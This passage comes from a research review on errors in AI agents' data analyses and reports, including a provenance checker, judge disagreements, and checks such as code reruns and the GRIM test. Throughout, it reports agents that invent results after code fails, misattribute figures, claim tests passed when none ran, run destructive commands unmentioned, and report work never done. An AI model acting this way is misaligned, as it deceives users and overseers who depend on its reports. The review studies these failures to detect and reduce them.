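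Chance matches also make the 81% less certain. If the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, and each had an 88% chance of matching something in the files, about 47 would have matched and six would not, the same split the researchers found. This comparison is rough, because a slightly altered result is probably more likely to match another result than a number invented from nothing is.

The better evidence for misattribution is that many of the matches closely resemble the claims. When the score given for a new method equals the old method's score on the same measure, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that only a few of the 47 matched unrelated lines such as timers, but they don't give a count for each pattern. So misattribution was probably common in these papers, but its exact share is uncertain.

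### How the provenance checker works

The researchers' own checker looks for a number and then tests whether the words around it fit the result it matches. It uses fixed rules and no language model:

1. **Collect the claims.** The checker takes every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper, along with the nearby words. For a number in a table, these are the row label, column header and caption. It skips whole numbers, and the evaluation left out numbers with only one significant digit.
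2. **Match the value.** It searches the result files for values that round to the reported number. For 0.8749, anything from 0.87485 to 0.87495 counts. A reported 8.04% also matches 0.0804. Matches in bulk data, such as very long lists, don't count as sources.
3. **Compare the words.** It scores each match by how many words the claim shares with the result's label and file name.
4. **Try ten decoys.** It shifts the last digit of the reported number up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and scores these false values in the same way. For 0.8749, the decoys run from 0.8739 to 0.8759.
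5. **Give a verdict.** It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high.

The score in step 3 is:

score = shared words / √(different words in both sets combined × words around the claim)

Dividing by the combined number of words penalises long, general labels that would overlap with almost any sentence. The decoys guard against another problem. If many false values score as well as the reported one, the files contain so many similar results that a match means little. The researchers express this as a p-value:

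p = (1 + decoys that score at least as high) / 11

The limit for p is 0.1, so the number passes with no such decoys (p = 1/11, or 0.09) and fails with one (p = 2/11, or 0.18).

Two examples show how the checker differs from a simple search. One paper reported that an entropy, a measure from quantum physics, rose to 0.8749 bits. The best match in the files was 0.87487, labeled `half_chain_entropy_bits`. It scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 values. The best of these was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, just below the threshold, so the checker did not certify the number. Human labelers agreed with both verdicts.

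The threshold is low enough to let some misattributed figures through. Suppose a result file for the example households lists `income_median` as 46.5 and `income_mean` as 47.0, and a report states, "The median income was 47.0 thousand dollars." The checker ignores short words and the file name, and compares "median", "income", "thousand" and "dollars" with the label `income_mean`. The two sets share only "income" and contain five distinct words in total, so the score is 1 / √(5 × 4) = 0.22. None of the decoys matches a result, so the checker would certify the mean as a median. The correct median, 46.5, would score 0.5.

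### Why "not certified" doesn't mean false

Leaving out the 45 numbers that were not claims, the checker's verdicts compare with the human labels as follows:

| Verdict | Traceable | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 78 | 7 |
| Not certified | 80 | 46 |

The checker was right about 78 of the 85 numbers it certified (92%), including 27 of 29 from papers the researchers had kept aside for a final test. They fixed the score and decoy limits before labelling any numbers, so they could not have adjusted the limits to fit the labels. But certification only means that a saved result supports the number, and the experiment behind that result may still be flawed.

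The checker failed to certify about half of the traceable numbers in the sample, or nearly two thirds after correcting for how the researchers chose the sample. Of the 126 numbers it did not certify, 80 were traceable, so treating all 126 as false would be wrong in most cases.

The researchers examined 37 of these missed numbers. In 13 cases, the checker found the correct result but scored it slightly too low, often because the sentence contained several numbers and many unrelated words. In six, the decoys matched equally well, usually because the files held a dense grid of similar results. In the other 18, a different result scored higher than the correct one.

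Adding the word score to the search raised the share of accepted numbers that were traceable, rather than misattributed, from 77% to 92%. Adding decoys did not raise this share further, and it made the checker miss more traceable numbers. But the decoys helped the checker reject numbers that the researchers had altered. It accepted 18.9% of these with the word score alone and 1.3% when it also used decoys. Decoys would therefore be most useful if an agent had invented a number.

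#### A language model as the checker

For each number, the researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labelling guide, the passage containing the number and the three best matches from the files, and asked it to choose one of the four labels.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for the number | 100% | 50 of 53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 19 of 53 |
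| Provenance checker | 49% | 7 of 53 |

Claude recognised far more of the traceable numbers, but all 19 figures it wrongly approved were misattributed. It also relied on the checker's software to find the three matches.

The checker and Claude worked best together. Of 129 numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. Claude accepted another 50 that the checker had not certified, and 40 of those were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend using the checker to approve what it can and a language model to help sort the rest for human review.

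### Differences between agents

The researchers then ran the checker on 99 papers, which contained 14,577 numbers. It couldn't process most of the other papers because they had too many files or the files were too large.

| Agent | Passed integrity check (of 15) | Papers checked | Numbers certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 4 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 7 | 63% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 15 | 17% |
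| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 8 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 14 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 13 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 15 | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 12 | 8% |

These percentages are not accuracy rates, because most uncertified numbers in the labelled sample were traceable. The figure for GPT-6 Astra also comes from only four papers, with 113 numbers in total.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the large gap between the two OpenAI agents and the others to differences in how traceable their numbers are. They argue that the checker works equally well on every agent's files, because it certified 50% of GPT-5.6 Sol's traceable numbers in the labelled sample and 49% of the other agents'. But they drew about 40% of the sample from numbers the checker had already certified, which makes the two rates more similar.

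The checker must have worked better than average on GPT-6 Astra's papers. If it certified 76% of the numbers and 92% of those certifications were correct, it recognised at least 70% of the traceable numbers, compared with about 35% across all agents. Part of the gap may therefore come from file labels that resemble the paper's wording. Such labels make results easier to check, but an agent without them may still report its numbers correctly.

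Claude Opus 5.5 received almost the same average integrity score as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The researchers suspect that the judge checked a few prominent figures, which were right, and missed problems in the rest. They read only 14 of the uncertified numbers, too few to test this explanation. Some were traceable, and others the agent had calculated while writing and never saved.

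### Changing the judge

The pass rate also depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers using the same instructions and criteria. It passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The two judges agreed on 22 of the 30.

Both judges found the fewest integrity problems in papers by OpenAI's agents and the most in papers by the open-weight agents, with Anthropic's in between, so the ranking doesn't depend only on an OpenAI model judging OpenAI's agents. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, failing them on 8.1% of criteria, while the official judge failed them on 16.7%. The sample was too small to establish whether this was favouritism, and the judges also ran in different software.

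Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Claude graded 26 of the 30 papers only once. In a separate test on 52 papers, Lee and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same integrity verdict in all four attempts for 69% of papers, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has checked by hand which judge was right when they disagreed.

### Invented results in an earlier test

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), an older study, found much more fabrication. It reported that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases, based on ten machine learning tasks that Claude Code carried out with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In eight of the ten, an LLM judge found that the results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of the actual experiment.

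These results often appeared after the code had failed to run. The agent then made up plausible-looking numbers, even when its instructions explicitly told it not to. Human reviewers noticed some cases because the numbers made no sense, as in one paper where random sampling scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. The judge found more cases because it could also read the code and logs.

Both studies can be right, partly because they count different things. The 80% is a share of tasks, while the 81% from Alfaqeeh and colleagues is a share of unsupported numbers. The 99 papers they checked had an average of 147 numbers each. If agents invented 1% of these at random, about 77% of papers would contain at least one invented number (1 − 0.99¹⁴⁷ = 0.77). Real inventions probably cluster in papers where an experiment failed, which would lower the share of affected papers.

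The agents and tasks also differed. The nine agents in the newer study used models from 2026 and had up to five further rounds to improve their work. They may have needed to fill fewer gaps, but we can't tell how much agents have improved without running both generations on the same tasks.

A third reason is that an invented number can have a source in the agent's files. *PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents reproduce results from physics papers, describes agents that write a results file using typed-in values or a simple formula after a simulation fails or runs too slowly. In one task, the agent built what looked like a complete simulation, but its figures came from a decay formula with constants typed into the program. Some of the results were wrong by orders of magnitude.

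If a paper quotes a number from such a file and describes it as the file does, an annotator who looks only for a matching result will label the number traceable, and the provenance checker could certify it too. Someone has to trace the number back through the code that created the file to discover that it was invented. The judge in Lee and colleagues' test looked for hard-coded results and found them in only two papers, which suggests they were uncommon there, unless the judge missed some.

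Invented and misattributed figures require different fixes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest preventing misattribution by inserting numbers into reports directly from clearly labelled result files instead of retyping them. *NumTrace* (2026), a method for auditing financial reports by agents, similarly records each number's source, stated meaning and derivation. Neither approach helps if the source file contains invented data.

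*From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes a system for the Earth sciences whose agents filled variables with random numbers when downloads failed, under names that suggested real model output. The system now stops when it detects made-up data being substituted, and a tool that can't reach its data must report the failure.

The same system once stated that an inland city was "approximately 392 kilometres from the nearest coastline". The data it had received did not include this distance. The number came from the model's general knowledge and was roughly right, so checking it against a map would not have shown that it was missing from the data.

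## Why do conclusions contradict the results they rest on?

An answer's conclusion can contradict its numbers even when every number comes from the right calculation. The household table can illustrate four kinds of contradiction.

| Kind of contradiction | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong sign or strength | "Mean income went from 45 to 47, so incomes fell" |
| Prose that disagrees with the output | The program ranks region E first for income, and the reply names region S |
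| Two statements that can't both be true | "Every household earned more in 2024" and, further down, "Two households earned less" |
| An analysis that never ran | "The result held when I left out the highest income", although no program did this |

A reader can find the first three by comparing the reply with the output, or one part of the reply with another, but needs a record of what the software ran to find the fourth. Most of the evidence again comes from agents that write reports after many steps, not from chatbots that answer a single question.

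### Failed tests that don't stop the analysis

Many analyses are valid only if the data pass a test first. Factories, for example, check their measuring instruments before using them to compare parts. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) takes such rules from Lean Six Sigma, a method for improving industrial processes, and tests whether agents follow them. Under one rule, the analysis may continue only if the instrument accounts for at most 30% of the variation in the study and can distinguish at least five levels.

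The researchers wrote 97 tasks about 15 industrial cases. For 40 decision points, they generated some datasets that pass the test and others that fail it, so an agent couldn't do well by always continuing or always stopping. The 13 agents chose the right next step 92% of the time when the data passed, but only 19% of the time when the data failed and they should have stopped or switched to another analysis.

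Some errors occurred because the agent had calculated the test result wrongly or not at all. But in 272 of the decisions where the data failed the test, the agent had recorded the correct result, and in 201 of these it still used the analysis that the result ruled out. In 174 of the 201, the failed test appears in the record before that analysis.

On 18 tasks, a chart showed that the manufacturing process was unstable, which rules out calculating a capability index such as:

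capability = (upper limit − lower limit) / (6 × standard deviation)

A process capability index compares the range a specification allows with the spread of the product. If the process is drifting, its past spread is a poor guide to future parts. Agents calculated an index anyway in 216 of 234 attempts.

An agent that runs a forbidden calculation does the reader no harm if it leaves the result out of its report. Peng and colleagues therefore had certified Six Sigma experts review reports from 11 of the agents without knowing which agent wrote each one. From 40 decisions where the data had failed the test, they estimate that agents acted on invalid evidence in 47% of reports (interval 31% to 61%). Of the 32 sampled decisions where the agent had taken the wrong route, 17 led to a forbidden conclusion or recommendation. In the other 15, the agent withheld the invalid result or used an alternative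 that the experts accepted.

The experts also found overstated claims at 30% of 20 decisions where the data had passed. Sound data therefore didn't guarantee a sound conclusion.

### Reports that conflict with the agent's own files

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared research reports with the code, logs and data behind them. Eight combinations of a model and agent software each worked on 100 tasks based on published science, making 800 runs.

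In one run, GPT-5 mini removed half of the connections in a small neural network and reported that this cut the network's energy use to about 596 picojoules. Its results file listed 1,191.4 picojoules, the same as before the change. The model had apparently halved the number while writing the report. It did state in the report that it assumed removed connections use no energy, but no program had calculated the saving.

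A chatbot can also draw too strong a conclusion from a correct ratio. DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared two object-detection systems that scored 0.015 and 0.150 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It reported a 9.8-fold improvement and "strong evidence" for the better system, although neither was accurate enough to use.

Another agent contradicted itself within one document. The abstract opened by reporting that a simple model for forecasting heating and cooling energy demand had 22.4% lower error than a neural network. But the neural network's R² was 0.076, so its predictions were little better than always guessing the average. In the review section, the agent wrote that this baseline was "almost certainly broken" and that the main finding was therefore "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added another comparison, but it left the document unchanged.

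Fei and colleagues found that in 82.5% of the runs, the agent named a serious flaw but kept its conclusion. An AI judge classified the runs, and it agreed well with human experts on 50 runs. But the researchers are less certain about this group of patterns than about the others, because identifying them takes more judgement than finding a mismatch between two files.

#### The right result with the wrong explanation

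A conclusion can also give the wrong reason for a result. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, asked agents to find a way to distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, using simulated flashes of light in ice. The agents ran the simulation themselves and had to explain their results.

Three agents noticed that early light matters and measured the share that arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event. At 10 metres, that share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons in the data, and the agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper first burst. But electron events contain far more light, so a few late arrivals lengthen the event, which leaves most of the light in its first quarter. None of the three agents calculated the share in a fixed window of one nanosecond, which in the same data is higher for muons (0.37) than for electrons (0.17).

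Claude Opus 4.6 gave a faulty explanation for a workable result in four of 20 runs, and two other leading models did so in three of eight runs combined. Two checks together caught all seven cases. The first tests the claim under slightly different conditions, such as another distance, and the second recalculates the result with a measure known to be correct. Users rarely have such a measure, but they can often try the first check by asking whether a pattern holds in another year or region.

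### Work that agents report but never do

Coding agents, which write and change software, often finish with a report of what they did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) samples 435 of these reports from real conversations with developers and compares each claim with the commands, files and output that came before it. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence, and 57 contained three or more such claims.

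The researchers classified the errors using a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user objected. A claim could belong to more than one category.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent announced that a database's tables would now exist, but its code discarded every command for creating them |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | "Pending todos: 6 → 14", when the agent had added four to the original six |
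| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence without testing it separately |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new version "healthy" on the strength of a check on the old one |

Users object to the errors they notice, so these shares may differ from the shares across all reports. Most of the agents had done real work but claimed more than it established.

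Reports can also describe work that was never done. In the AutoResearch study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro described a "robustness check" based on a catalogue of 30 passages from one historical text and 14 items from another. Its code contained no such catalogue, only about 20 features the agent had scored itself. An LLM judge that did not compare the report with the code gave the work full marks.

In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and modify other agents, six reports on newly built agents conflicted with the records. In four of these reports, the coding agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. Of the 33 modified agents delivered, 13 made at least one claim that contradicted their own logs or output.

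Coding agents differ in how often they misreport their work. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test that compared 14 agents' final messages with their command logs. It counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests had passed when it had run none, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and reported almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI did at least one of these things in five of 18 runs, Anthropic's Claude Code did in two, and most of the others never did.

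Older systems had the same problem. In the 2025 MLR-Bench tests, an agent made up results after its code failed. Eulig cites a 2025 evaluation of AI Scientist, an early automated research system, in which 42% of experiments failed and the system's own review scores did not reflect hallucinations.

Omissions can mislead a reader as much as false claims. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) tested how well readers could answer questions about the state of an agent's work. Across three coding agents, readers who had only the final report scored 39 to 49 percentage points lower than readers who had the full record, and missing information accounted for the largest part of the gap.

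### Does the model trust its own reasoning over the tool?

One possible explanation is that a model reaches an answer by reasoning and then disregards a program that gives a different one. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, found this in small open models that solve maths problems with Python. One problem asks for the smallest distance, a, between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9, and wants a². With u = x², the squared distance is:

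u + (u/2 − 9)² = u²/4 − 8u + 81

This is smallest at u = 16, where it equals 17. The model's program printed 17, but the model answered 18, the value it had reached in its reasoning.

An LLM audit of more than 32,000 answers found that the model's reasoning conflicted with the tool's result in 40% to 60% of the wrong answers. In more than half of these conflicts, the model followed its own reasoning. For every model and dataset examined in detail, the model had ignored a correct tool result in at least 15% of the errors.

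Following the tool every time would not be a good rule, because the program itself may be wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate how confident the model was when it wrote the code:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Each p is the probability of the model's most likely token at one point in the code. Above a set threshold, the software instructs the model to accept the result. Below it, the software instructs the model to reconsider. This raised average accuracy on five maths tests by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points. A chatbot user can't apply the method because it requires access to the model's probabilities and inserts text into its reasoning.

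This explanation is weaker for data questions, because a model can work out a geometry problem without a tool but can't calculate the mean of a million rows without one. The explanation does fit cases where the model is likely to give a certain answer even without the data, as when Copilot reported national differences after its own keyword count showed none.

### Losing the right number before the answer

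A model can also compute the correct value but base its answer on something else. Agent software often saves long tool output to a file instead of putting it in the model's input. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* tested how this affects answers, using a chemistry simulator and 158 multiple-choice questions.

The simulator writes its results to a report, and an agent can also request a second file with values of its choice. In one run, both contained the right acidity (pH), but the report gave it as 2.751 and the second file as 2.75065. The agent, GPT-5.1, read only the second file, cut off the last digits and chose 2.750, which was wrong.

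When the report was in a file, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 didn't open it in 42% to 60% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't open it in about 10%. To separate this effect from mistakes in the simulation, the researchers took 131 questions, stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation on each, and continued each run in two ways. GPT-5.2 answered 71.2% of the questions correctly with the report in its input and 61.8% with the report in a file.

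The researchers then tried two instructions, one on how to round correctly and one to use the report as the source. The last column covers only runs in which the model received the correct value.

| Model | Added instruction | Report never opened | Correct after seeing the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | How to round | 55.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Which file to use | 0.0% | 98.8% |
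| GPT-5.1 | None | 48.7% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | How to round | 45.9% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | Which file to use | 1.6% | 99.2% |

Naming the file nearly eliminated the loss, but the rounding rule did not help. The report already gives each value to the same number of digits as the answer options, so a model that reads it does not need to round.

Most users wouldn't mind 2.750 instead of 2.751, and the answer options made this small difference decisive. But some agents answered with a different quantity from their own files, such as a logarithm. A user with a data question can apply the same remedy by naming the output table the answer should come from.

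### Does the answer follow from the steps shown?

A third explanation is that the model settles on a conclusion early, and the steps it displays don't determine that conclusion. Suppose a model writes that mean incomes are 68 in region E and 46.5 in region S, and concludes that incomes are higher in E. If a user changes the 68 to 40 and asks for the conclusion again, the model should now answer S.

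Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, made edits like this in four kinds of task. In one, the model wrote a query to check a statement about a table and then gave a verdict. The researchers swapped a column or an operator in the query and asked for a new verdict. They compared two shares:

- **Consistent before the edit:** the answer matches the model's own steps.
- **Consistent throughout:** the answer matches the original steps and also the edited ones.

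These are the results for Qwen3-235B, the largest of the 12 open models tested:

| Task | Before the edit | Throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about tables | 66% | 56% |
| Chemistry grading with a checklist | 83% | 70% |
| Fact-checking with sub-questions | 45% | 10% |
| Tracing a program's variables | 74% | 16% |

The drop was largest for program traces, where the model could ignore the edited trace and work out the result from the program. On the table task, the first column matters more, because about a third of the verdicts didn't match the model's own query before anyone changed the query.

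A model isn't always at fault for ignoring an edit, because the researchers often replaced a correct step with a wrong one, and the standard instructions didn't tell the model to expect changes. But more forceful instructions didn't reliably help. When the researchers told Qwen3-8B to treat the steps as the final authority, its score for consistency throughout rose from 52% to 63% on chemistry grading but fell from 31% to 21% on fact-checking.

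Results were much better when the model passed its steps to a program that calculated the answer. The gap between the two shares fell below three percentage points in most cases. With this method, the model can't contradict its own steps, although the steps may still be wrong.

#### Reporting the plan instead of the results

In a related explanation, Fei and colleagues suggest that agents writing long reports describe the work they meant to do instead of the work they did. In 72.1% of their runs, the report's description of the method didn't match the code. They didn't test the explanation by changing the plan while keeping the results the same, so it remains an interpretation.

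In five runs of Eulig's study, the instructions contained a false claim about which particle produces more early light. All five agents rejected it after looking at their data, so they could give up an expectation when the task drew attention to it. But one of them then checked a claim of its own less carefully. It defended its preferred measure by saying that muons have a natural spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, when its own table listed 6.73.

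In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in more than 25,000 runs by agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Agents collected evidence and then did not use it in 68% of runs, and they revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the tested models, labelled the steps. Unused evidence was most common, at 82%, in routine procedures, where a result often gives no reason to change course.

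All three explanations have some support, and they can apply to the same answer. None of these studies measured how much each contributes when someone asks a chatbot about a dataset.

### Mistake or dishonesty?

A false claim is a mistake if the agent had no sign that it was wrong, but closer to dishonesty if the agent had the contrary result and wrote the claim to mislead the reader. A log can show what information the agent had, but rarely whether it meant to mislead.

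The todo count of 14 looks like a simple arithmetic error. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported "All clean" after a code check, but its command had hidden all the output except a summary. The agent was careless to filter the output, but it had not seen the problem it failed to report.

The heating study is harder to judge. The agent led with a comparison that it had already identified as probably meaningless, but it included the criticism in the same document. Only someone who stopped at the abstract would be misled.

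A run by MiniMax M3 comes closer to deception. It needed figures from a published trial, but they were inside images, and the tool that fetched the page returned a message saying it could not supply or estimate them. The agent filled in averages from fragments of text and an assumed weight gain for the control group, then reported effects with confidence intervals and a p-value of 0.047. It described this step as a reconstruction in its code, which is evidence that it wasn't trying to hide it, but the precise statistics gave the false impression that they came from real measurements.

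An agent's later admission that a claim was wrong doesn't explain why the agent made it. Training could also produce a habit of overstating without any plan to deceive. Yang and colleagues warn that evaluators who reward confident accounts of success may teach models to write them. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate tool output, which learned to add assurances of success. These assurances raised its scores from an AI judge but did not make it more accurate.

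### Remedies tested on whole reports

Agents may continue after a failed test because they assume the user wants a finished analysis. Peng and colleagues tested this by telling the agents that stopping for a good reason counts as completing the task.

| Agent | Right when data failed: before → after | Right when data passed: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23% → 79% | 82% → 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17% → 44% | 81% → 81% |
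| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19% → 25% | 82% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23% → 23% | 79% → 77% |

GPT-6 Astra improved most, but also stopped or changed course more often when it should have continued. The other 12 agents stayed below 50% accuracy on failed data. In a smaller test, the researchers gave agents the actual rules, such as which test must come before which analysis. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on failed data by 25 points without making it stop unnecessarily, but lowered GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on sound data by 42 points.

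Another remedy is to check the finished report against the record. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the record and a guide based on their categories of error. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The team that devised the categories also labelled the test reports, which may favour the detector. FaithDetector also needs the full record, which many chatbots don't show.

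Requiring clearer replies can also reduce errors. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that 54% of 480 replies from eight models were hard to use, mostly because they referred to files or labels that the user had never seen. In a further test, explicit requirements for the reply lowered this rate from 52% to 43% and also reduced factual errors and omissions. Having a second model rewrite the reply lowered the rate to 36%. Only telling the model about its reader did not help.

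Fei and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, under which software would refuse a report until the agent had fixed any serious flaw it had itself identified. They have not tested the rule.

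## Which checks catch wrong answers, and what does each miss?

A check compares an answer with something else, such as the program's output or another answer, and catches only errors that make the two differ. The table shows four common checks applied to the household data.

| Check | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the saved code | The code prints 47, but the reply gives 74 | The code averages income_2023, and the reply calls the result the 2024 mean |
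| Repeat the question | One run drops the last row and gives 41, while the others give 47 | Every run uses income_2023 and gives 45 |
| Recompute figures from one another | "Six households, total 282, mean 48" | "Six households, total 270, mean 45", both from 2023 |
| Ask a second model | The first model misquotes 77 as 71 | Both models take "income" to mean income_2023 |

Using the wrong year's incomes can get past all four checks, because the mistake can affect both sides of the comparison.

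### Rerunning the code

A rerun should start in a new session with the original file. Otherwise, a filter left over from an earlier request could produce the same wrong number again. The code must also calculate its result, since a program that only prints a typed-in number, such as 47, will print the same number on every rerun.

Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, built these conditions into software for AI agents that write research papers. Each number in the paper needs a recipe, which is a short Python program that the agent writes to calculate the figure from the original data without rounding it. The software reruns the recipe and accepts a number with d decimal places if:

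|recipe's value − printed number| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

For a mean printed as 47.0, the recipe must return a value from 46.95 to 47.05. It must read an original data file, and it must not contain the printed number or round its result.

The researchers tested two checks on numbers that Claude models had added or changed while revising papers. They drew 300 numbers at random and recomputed 122 by hand, including every number on which two AI auditors had disagreed, and found 16 errors. Rerunning the recipes caught 14 of the errors, and searching the stored results for a matching value caught three.

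| Printed | Correct | Cause | Caught by rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0% | −3.05% | Rounding | Yes |
| 48 points | 24 points | 48 of 200 episodes, reported as percentage points | Yes |
| 19.6% | 19.7% | Division by a different total | No |
| 14 series | 12 series | Two variants counted as separate series | No |

The rerun missed only two errors. In both, the recipe calculated a slightly different quantity from the one in the sentence. The rerun also flagged 24 of 193 numbers that both AI auditors had judged correct, twice as many as the 12 errors it caught by the same standard. A flagged number therefore needs checking before anyone changes it.

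A check also has to run to catch errors. In another experiment, researchers planted up to six wrong numbers in each of 24 papers, which Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised. An average of 3.08 errors per paper remained without the check, 2.96 when the model could choose to run it, and none when the software ran it automatically after each edit. The model corrected errors that favoured a paper's main results even when it was instructed not to weaken those results.

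The software could easily catch these errors because each came with a recipe that gave the correct value. The experiment shows that offering a check may not be enough, though this varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 left no errors even when running the check was optional.

### Repeating the question

*One Run Is Not Enough* (Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho, 2026) studies how much a model's answers change when it receives the same question 100 times. The researchers call this a Monte Carlo protocol, after the statistical method of learning from many random trials. They tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, on 41 questions from statistics courses at the University of Edinburgh. The tests ran from March to June 2025, and the researchers don't claim that the results apply to newer models.

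Each run received a score from 0 to 3, with up to one point each for finishing the task, matching the reference answer and providing code that runs elsewhere. The researchers measured instability as the standard deviation of these scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A value of 0 means every run got the same score, and 1 means half the runs scored 3 and half scored 0. They treated anything above 0.3 as a significant difference.

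| Type of question (GPT-4o) | Instability |
|---|---|
| Data preparation, easy | 0.00 |
| Data preparation, medium | 0.66 |
| Data preparation, hard | 0.81 |
| Charts, medium | 0.99 |
| Predictive models such as regression, hard | 1.00 |

Ni and colleagues compare a single run on the most unstable questions to a coin toss. Some of these values come from very few questions, and the benchmark has only one hard question on data preparation. The score also depends on whether the code runs elsewhere, so two runs that give the same answer can score differently.

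One task was to fit a regression, a line that predicts professors' evaluation scores from ratings of their looks. Across 100 runs, 99% of the replies interpreted the coefficients correctly and 92% gave accurate numerical results. But 51% didn't mention the p-value, the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong if there were really none. The task required only the regression output and the equation, so the omission doesn't make those answers wrong, but a user who wants to know whether the relationship could be due to chance may need to ask.

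Few users will repeat a question 100 times. If a model makes a random mistake in 20% of runs, three runs will include both right and wrong answers 48% of the time, five runs 67% and ten runs 89%.

#### Why agreement doesn't prove an answer right

A question also has an instability of 0 if the model fails it the same way every time. Repeating a question exposes random mistakes, but every run uses the same model, data and wording, so the runs can also repeat the same mistake. In an earlier example, 16 of 30 attempts to read a Treasury balance gave the same wrong digit.

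Rerunning a model's code can also miss errors caused by an ambiguous question. Rosidi (2026), in *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra for the average delivery time in a table of 40 orders. The model's code measured the time from shipping to arrival, which was 2.6 days, but Rosidi wanted the time from order to arrival, which was 6.09 days. Rerunning the code would give 2.6 again, and so would new code that measured from the shipping date.

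Disagreement between runs doesn't prove that an answer is wrong either. The chatbot may make different but reasonable choices in each run, for example about how to handle rows with missing values, and the user can learn from the difference that there was a choice to make.

### Checking whether the figures fit together

Some checks need only the reply. A total divided by a count should equal the mean, and a figure should be the same wherever it appears. Researchers have used more elaborate versions of these checks on published papers since before chatbots existed.

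#### Means that can't exist

The GRIM test, short for Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means, checks whether a mean is possible. If 25 people each give a whole-number answer, their total must be a whole number. A mean of 3.48 is possible because 87 / 25 = 3.48. A mean of 3.47 is not, because the total would have to be between 86.625 and 86.875. In general, for N answers and a mean M with D decimal places, a whole number must lie in this range:

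(M − ½ × 10⁻ᴰ) × N ≤ total < (M + ½ × 10⁻ᴰ) × N

The mean satisfaction score in the example is 21 / 6 = 3.50. If a chatbot leaves out the last household, it gets 16 / 5 = 3.20. Six whole-number scores can't average 3.20, so the test catches the omission. If the chatbot misreads the last score as 4 instead of 5, it gets 20 / 6 = 3.33. That mean is wrong but possible, so the test misses it. The test would also miss all five wrong means for income_2024 in the opening table of errors, because each one multiplied by six is a whole number.

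The test becomes weaker as the number of answers grows. With 25 answers, only 25 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so about three quarters of randomly chosen means would fail. With 100 answers, every ending is possible, so none of those means would fail.

The GRIM test can also raise false alarms, as *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) explains. One of the paper's examples is a dispute over whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic flagged several means as impossible, but some were possible because, as the original researchers replied, each participant's score combined two or three ratings.

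#### p-values that don't match

A program called statcheck does something similar for p-values. According to *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science*, it works in three steps:

1. It searches the text for test results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association (APA).
2. It recalculates each p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, a number that depends on the sample size.
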